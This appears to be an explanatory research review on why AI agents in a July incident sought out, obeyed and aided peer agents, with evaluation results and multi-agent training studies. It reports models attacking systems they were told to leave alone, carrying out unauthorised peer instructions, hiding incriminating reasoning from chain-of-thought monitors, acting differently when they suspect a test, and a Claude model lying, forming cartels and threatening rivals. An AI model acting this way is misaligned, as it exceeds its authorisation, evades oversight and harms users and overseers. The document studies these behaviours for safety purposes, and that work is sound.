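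One test used very hard ExploitGym tasks, much like those in the incident, and planted a second copy of the flag in a nearby system that the agent was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI also found some speculation about other agents and the chance of contacting them in 43% of sampled GPT-5.6 Sol attempts, compared with below 4% for Astra. Astra arguably tried to make contact in 0.2% of attempts.

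Astra was stuck nearly as often as its predecessor. It solved the assigned problem legitimately in only 1.3% of attempts, so easier tasks don't explain why it stopped looking for help. This suggests that a hopeless task alone isn't enough to make every capable model seek out other agents. Some property of the model matters too, although the test can't show that GPT-5.6 Sol acquired it in group training.

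The fall from 43% to 4% may also overstate the change, because it depends on what the models wrote in their chains of thought. OpenAI reports that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to reveal incriminating information there, so Astra might consider contacting others more often than it writes about doing so. The finding that Astra did not attack the planted system does not have this weakness, because it is based on Astra's actions.

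A second test examined how models respond to peers once they have found them. The agent had a web-browsing task but no internet access, only a simulated message board stored in its browser. The board contained messages from apparent peers urging it to disclose private information, promise future favours or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to make such behaviour more likely. The table gives results for attempts in which the agent found the board:

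| Model | Tried to communicate with the apparent peers | Carried out an unauthorised instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna are smaller relatives of Astra that OpenAI described later in September. Astra and GPT-6 Sol tried to communicate about equally often, but only GPT-6 Sol ever carried out the requests in the messages. A model's tendency to contact peers can therefore vary separately from its tendency to obey them, and a developer may need to correct each. Luna found the board in 76% of attempts, compared with at least 96% for the others, and did not respond even when it found it.

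The message-board test also compares one model in two settings. OpenAI repeated it with "dots", always-on assistants that run on Astra in a different harness. Dots never engaged with the board, whereas Astra engaged in 27% of attempts in the original test. The rules for dots restrict contact with outside agents unless the user explicitly asks for it, which probably accounts for much of the difference. This result is more relevant to the July agents' behaviour than the hundredfold drop in intrusions, because it concerns communication.

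None of these tests covers the most puzzling behaviour from July, in which agents helped peers even when doing so put them at a disadvantage. The planted messages asked for plainly improper actions, which are easier to refuse than a stuck peer's request for a useful hint. OpenAI also says its measurements do not cover a behaviour it noticed in internal testing, where agents in its coding tool contact other agents working for the same user.

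Astra may also behave better when it suspects a test. Apollo Research found signs of such suspicion in 50.6% of Astra's samples at the highest reasoning effort. It concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of deception and sabotage were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment. AISI found that Astra still attacked outside projects in 12% of runs with unclear instructions, which is a further reason for doubt, although Astra often remarked that those environments might be simulated.

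### Why a correction would not reveal the cause

Even a completely successful correction would not show which explanation of the July incident is right. Suppose one model learned to obey peers while training as a subagent, and another learned to do so from human writing. A developer then trains both on tasks where obeying an unauthorised message lowers the score. Both models become less likely to obey and eventually ignore the message board, even though they learned the habit in different ways.

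OpenAI also changed many things at once. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the improvements ranged from the composition of the pretraining data to how it graded Astra during reinforcement learning. Any of these changes could have caused Astra's better results, and they might include changes to group training that OpenAI has not described. The tests can show that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but not which change caused the improvement, let alone what first made the models cooperate.

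Removing the suspected training is more informative than adding training against its effects. Anderson describes an example from Anthropic in which Claude lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated competition between businesses run by agents. Anthropic attributed this to two kinds of training, one specific to business and one meant to help Claude resist hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared.

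This comes much closer to testing the cause, although Anthropic removed both kinds together and a new model is likely to differ in other ways too. If training Claude to withstand hostile agents helped make it ruthless towards its rivals, OpenAI's plans to teach models to distrust their peers could likewise stop unwanted cooperation but lead to conflict instead.

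## Whether group training and self-play transfer in controlled experiments

OpenAI and Anthropic have not published enough about their training for outsiders to trace a behaviour back to it. In open experiments, researchers choose the training and can train a second model without the group training for comparison. In these experiments, skill at teamwork carries over to new problems, to larger teams and partly to new games. The experiments provide much less evidence about disposition, because they mostly score agents on tasks that call for cooperation.

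### Four agents with one number each

*Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (Burtenshaw and Rasul, November 2026) provides a training recipe that takes about five hours to run and costs roughly $50. Burtenshaw and Rasul both work at Hugging Face, the company that the July agents attacked. Four agents share one small open-weight model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 600 million parameters. Each agent receives only a whole number from 1 to 99 and its teammates' names. The team succeeds if any member submits all four numbers in order.

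The agents have to exchange messages, because an agent that guessed the other three numbers would be right about once in 160,000 tries. Each agent gets the team's score, minus a penalty for the amount of text the team generates.

oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese news report on the experiment, puts the success rate at 6.6% over the first five training updates and 82.3% over the last five of 75. 智东西's *Hugging Face工程师新研究* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the same figures. The text generated per team fell by 37.4%, from about 13,000 tokens to about 8,000.

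Those success rates were measured during training. On 32 problems held back from training, the final model solved 26, or 81%. The skill therefore transferred with almost no loss to new problems in the same harness, which is the closest kind of transfer. With so few problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 91%. A separate run with TRL, Hugging Face's training library, reached 60.9% on held-out problems by its fiftieth update.

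Untrained teams scored 37.5% when they had eight attempts at each problem and only the best one counted. This is close to the 42% expected from eight independent attempts with a 6.6% chance of success each. The untrained model could therefore already do the task occasionally, and training made it succeed routinely. Training also saved a lot of text, since the eight attempts took about 103,000 tokens per problem.

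The agents in this experiment improved at a skill. They had a messaging tool and a common goal, and none could succeed alone. The experiment also can't show whether a team is better than a single agent. 智东西 reports that later posts in the series will compare the two on tasks that one agent can complete.

### From four agents to sixteen

Burtenshaw and Rasul adapted their task from an experiment in *s3* by Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), who trained a model in teams of four and then tested it in teams of up to sixteen. This is only a limited change of partners, because every partner is still a copy of the same model.

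The number task gets harder as the team grows, since one agent has to collect every other member's number. Suppose each transfer, from sending a number to recording it correctly, works 95% of the time. A given agent would then get the full list 86% of the time in a team of four, but only 46% in a team of sixteen. For the larger team to reach 86%, each transfer would have to work 99% of the time.

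Habits that suit only a team of four would also fail in a team of sixteen. An agent with three teammates can face 8 combinations of who has and hasn't reported, while an agent with fifteen can face 32,768. The agent in the larger team needs a general rule, such as waiting until every teammate has reported. Jha and colleagues also gave the agents random names in each run, so they could not learn to rely on a particular teammate.

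With eight agents, the trained teams solved over 25 times as many problems as the strongest alternative. The alternative must have solved fewer than 4% of the problems, so the trained teams' success rate may still have been modest. But the result is good evidence that the agents had learned something more general than how to work in a group of four.

A lone agent could solve the second task. Each agent explored its own copy of a maze, in which one of 27 end rooms was the exit. Searching the whole maze could take 780 moves, usually more than an agent could make within its limit of 8,192 tokens. All agents saw the doors in the same order, so they tended to repeat one another's searches unless they reported where they had been.

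In this task, a larger group does better even if its members never communicate. If each agent has a 20% chance of finding the exit, at least one of four will find it 59% of the time, and at least one of sixteen 97% of the time. Jha and colleagues therefore compared their teams with equal numbers of agents that had trained and worked alone, giving every agent the same token allowance. The communicating teams cut repeated work by nearly half and beat the separate agents by up to 9.4 percentage points.

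The controls also included teams that had the messaging tools but no reinforcement learning, a comparison that Kimi Team's published results lack.

However, the agents' prompt encouraged cooperation. It described the shared objective and suggested useful kinds of message, though it also told the agents that they had no assigned roles and were free to work alone. For the number task, it included example messages. The maze agents also began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make agents much better at cooperating when their instructions invite it.

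### What the shared reward changed

Jha and colleagues gave every member of a team the same reward:

team reward = success × (1 − 0.25 × fraction of the team's token allowance used)

Success is 1 if at least one member reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its allowance gets 0.875. As in *DecArena*, the training method compared eight separate teams on each problem.

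When each agent was instead rewarded for its own success, cooperation declined. Jha and colleagues describe this as a social dilemma, much like a public goods game. In the number task, this is probably because sending a number uses tokens and helps only the other agents. An agent scores slightly better if it reads messages without sending any, but if every agent learns to do this, none of them can complete the list.

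This result supports the prediction that a shared reward will reinforce giving information away and an individual reward will not. It also gives some support to the group-reward explanation of the July incident, since agents on the message board mostly shared findings with no clear benefit to their own tasks. But a more capable model might share information even under an individual reward, by trading numbers, so the result does not show that only a shared reward could have produced the July behaviour.

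The reward counts only the team's best result. Jha and colleagues decided against adding up the members' scores because that would reward teams just for being larger. They also decided against averaging the scores because that would reward each agent for being right individually, which would encourage agents to solve the problem separately and then argue towards a consensus.

Rewarding a group for its best result can still favour self-sacrifice. In the earlier example, five agents each had a 0.3 chance of success, and one could give up its own task to raise the others to 0.5. If all five shared a reward for at least one success, the sacrifice would raise their chance of earning it from 83% to 94%. An agent also gains nothing by protecting its own answer once a teammate has the right one. Success rates on team tasks cannot show whether an agent trained this way would still neglect its own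 answer when an evaluator scored that answer separately.

The reward also gives agents little reason to stop when they are stuck, because a failed team gets zero whether it has used a tenth of its token allowance or all of it. Jha and colleagues chose this design because penalizing failed teams for token use would encourage them to quit early.

### New games

A new game is a bigger change than a new maze, because the rules and the useful moves are different. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, trained Qwen3 models on three games in which players have to coordinate with teammates and work out one another's hidden roles. The training combined supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the outcome of each game. They then tested the models on the same three games and on three others, against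 Gemma-3-27B, a much stronger model than the one with four billion parameters in the table:

| Games | Win rate before training | Win rate after training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three games used in training | 33% | 81% | 48 |
| Three games held out | 39% | 54% | 15 |

Slightly less than a third of the gain carried over to the new games. This was still more than the gain from better prompt instructions, which raised the win rate by only about 6 points across the same games. He and colleagues also found that training improved models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

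The figures don't separate the effects of the two stages of training, so some of the transfer may come from imitating examples rather than from playing. A higher win rate also doesn't show whether the model became more cooperative or more deceptive, because a player in a game with hidden roles can win more often by helping its teammates, spotting liars or lying more convincingly.

The same caution applies to self-play, which might improve a model's reasoning without changing how it treats other agents. Zhang's map of the field lists two self-play methods, SPIRAL and MARSHAL, and a method for training models to collaborate, MAPoRL. It marks all three as directly studying rewards and credit assignment, but none as directly studying safety. If practice at such games raises a model's mathematics score, the skill has transferred to a very different task, but the score doesn't measure whether the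 model now seeks out other agents or distrusts them.

### Orchestrators with new tasks

The Conductor is a seven-billion-parameter model from the Japanese company Sakana AI. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained it to direct seven worker models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The workers' weights stayed frozen.

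For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step contains an instruction, the worker assigned to it and a list of the earlier answers the worker may see. In one example, the Conductor told one model to design an algorithm and another to write it in Python. The reward was 1 if the final answer was right, 0.5 if it was wrong and 0 if the software could not read the plan.

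Training lasted 200 rounds and used only 960 problems. Early on, the Conductor gave sensible instructions but did not have workers check one another's answers. By the end it was using workers as planners, telling them to share their reasoning and having them verify and improve answers. Nielsen and colleagues then tested it on new questions from four areas it had trained on and on three benchmarks it had not:

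| Benchmark | In training areas | Best single worker | Conductor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Yes | 99.0 | 99.4 |
| MMLU | Yes | 93.5 | 94.1 |
| RLPR | Yes | 42.20 | 44.75 |
| LiveCodeBench | Yes | 82.90 | 83.93 |
| AIME25 | No | 90.8 | 93.3 |
| BigCodeBench | No | 37.51 | 37.86 |
| GPQA Diamond | No | 84.8 | 87.5 |

The Conductor's lead was no smaller on the unfamiliar benchmarks, which is good evidence that it had learned more than how to handle its training questions. But the leads are small. The 2.5-point lead on AIME25 amounts to less than one of its 30 problems, and the lead on BigCodeBench is about a third of a point.

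The table also compares a team with a single model, so it doesn't isolate the effect of training. A fairer test compared the Conductor with other ways of using the same workers, such as letting one model revise its answer up to five times or choosing among the workers by other methods. The Conductor outperformed all of these in the four areas it had trained on.

### Orchestrators with new workers

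Nielsen and colleagues also trained the Conductor on randomly chosen subsets of the workers, so that it could cope when some were unavailable and would not always rely on the same one. They describe the result as adapting to arbitrary sets of agents, but the subsets all came from the pool the Conductor already knew. Replacing a missing GPT-5 with a worker it has used before is easier than adapting to an unfamiliar one.

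The Conductor also learned to call itself as a worker, so that it could look at the result of its first plan and write another. It learned this in a further round of training, in which such calls were added to half of the samples, so the result is not evidence that skill in one role carries over to another without practice.

In *E3-ORCH*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) address new workers more directly. Their orchestrator receives a profile of each worker's abilities, cost and tools. It sets an intermediate goal, plans the subtasks, assigns them to workers and decides whether to continue. Only the orchestrator is trained. They report that it outperformed the strongest alternatives by 0.7 to 3.8 points across seven benchmarks, and that its skill also transferred to combinations of agents it had not encountered before evaluation.

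Profiles make this kind of transfer easier because the orchestrator can compare the subtask with a new worker's description instead of having to discover what the worker can do. In July, an agent that came across a stranger's message had no such description from a trusted source. Success with accurately described workers is therefore weak evidence about how an orchestrator would judge an unknown peer.

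The training method also partly addresses a problem Zhang raised, that an ordinary run cannot show what would have happened without a particular subagent. Liu and colleagues keep everything that happened up to a decision, have the orchestrator decide again, and run the rest of the task from there. In the bridge example, they could start from the same point and compare a plan with three searchers to a plan with one.

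A separate reward favours the cheaper of the alternatives. This should discourage delegation that adds cost without improving the answer, so orchestration training need not produce an agent that always delegates. It also gives the orchestrator some incentive to stop when further work would add little, although Liu and colleagues do not reward stopping separately.

All of these results come from orchestrators working in the role they trained for, so they don't show whether an orchestrator would try to take charge among equals, as the agent PHASEONE[big] did in July, or how it would respond to another agent's orders.

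### Testing disposition

A direct test of disposition would have a group-trained model work alone or beside unfamiliar agents, without asking it to cooperate. Researchers could then count how often it looked for other agents, obeyed them or adopted their goals, and compare it with a model trained alone. The success rates, win rates and benchmark scores in these experiments do not directly measure those behaviors.

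*Co-RL* (Li, 2026) at least tests models on something other than teamwork. The method trains several models together, each with its own weights, and scores each one using signals from its peers instead of known answers. Average results improved by 3.0–8.6% on seven text benchmarks and by 2.3–7.2% on four that combine text with other material, such as images. Groups that mixed kinds and sizes of model did better because their members were less likely to make the same mistakes.

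These gains are in reasoning skill. A model that depends on its peers for reward might also learn to conform by giving answers they will accept. A benchmark score can't show whether this happened, because agreeing with good peers and reasoning well both lead to right answers.

The *s3* experiment includes a team of one, which comes closer to the situation of an isolated agent. If an agent trained in a team kept trying to send messages when it had no teammates, this would be a sign of a lasting habit. Researchers would have to examine its attempted messages to find out, because the habit would not show up in its success rate, except perhaps as a small loss from wasted tokens.

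The *s3* method, like other cooperative training, could leave agents too trusting, because every message they receive during training comes from a copy that shares their reward. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* raises the same worry about larger models, that outsiders could trick agents trained to collaborate into working against their users.

OpenAI used a simulated message board to measure models' contact with apparent peers and obedience to them. These are almost exactly the behaviours in question, but OpenAI has not disclosed how much group training each tested model had. Training in the open experiments is well documented, but their scores measure success rather than these behaviours. The two kinds of result can't be combined because they concern different models.

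### From small models to frontier ones

OpenAI's training seems more like the *s3* experiment than like Kimi's training, because OpenAI's agents can message one another. In interviews reported by Understanding AI, Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said the company also encourages its agents to achieve objectives together. This is consistent with a shared reward but doesn't establish that there is one. Brown also called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train", so OpenAI's methods may differ from the simple ones that work on small models.

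The experiments also differ greatly in size. A team of sixteen in the maze could generate at most about 131,000 tokens in total, whereas a single transcript from July was often many millions of tokens long. Small teams with short tasks have no time to develop coordinators, recruiters or rules for shared resources as the July agents did, so not finding these in a small experiment would be weak evidence that larger groups wouldn't develop them.

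Models of different ability may also learn different things from the same reward. Hugging Face's small model began with a success rate of 6.6% and mainly had to learn to pass numbers on reliably. A frontier model could probably do this without group training. If all eight teams succeed on a problem, *s3*'s reward differs between them only by how many tokens they used, so the model would mainly learn to write less. To teach a frontier model to cooperate, a developer would need tasks on which even capable agents often fail to work together.

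He and colleagues found that training improved performance at three model sizes, the largest about nineteen times the smallest, which makes it less likely that such gains are peculiar to very small models. But the finding concerns skill at games, and a disposition could change with size in either direction. A more capable model might apply a lesson about teammates to any agent it meets. It might also be better at recognising when an agent is not a teammate, and cooperate only where its training had rewarded it.

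The harness also limits what small experiments can show about the July incident. Like most published designs, the *s3* experiment gives agents a ready-made channel, so a model of any size could complete this training without ever having to choose between working alone and opening an unauthorised channel.
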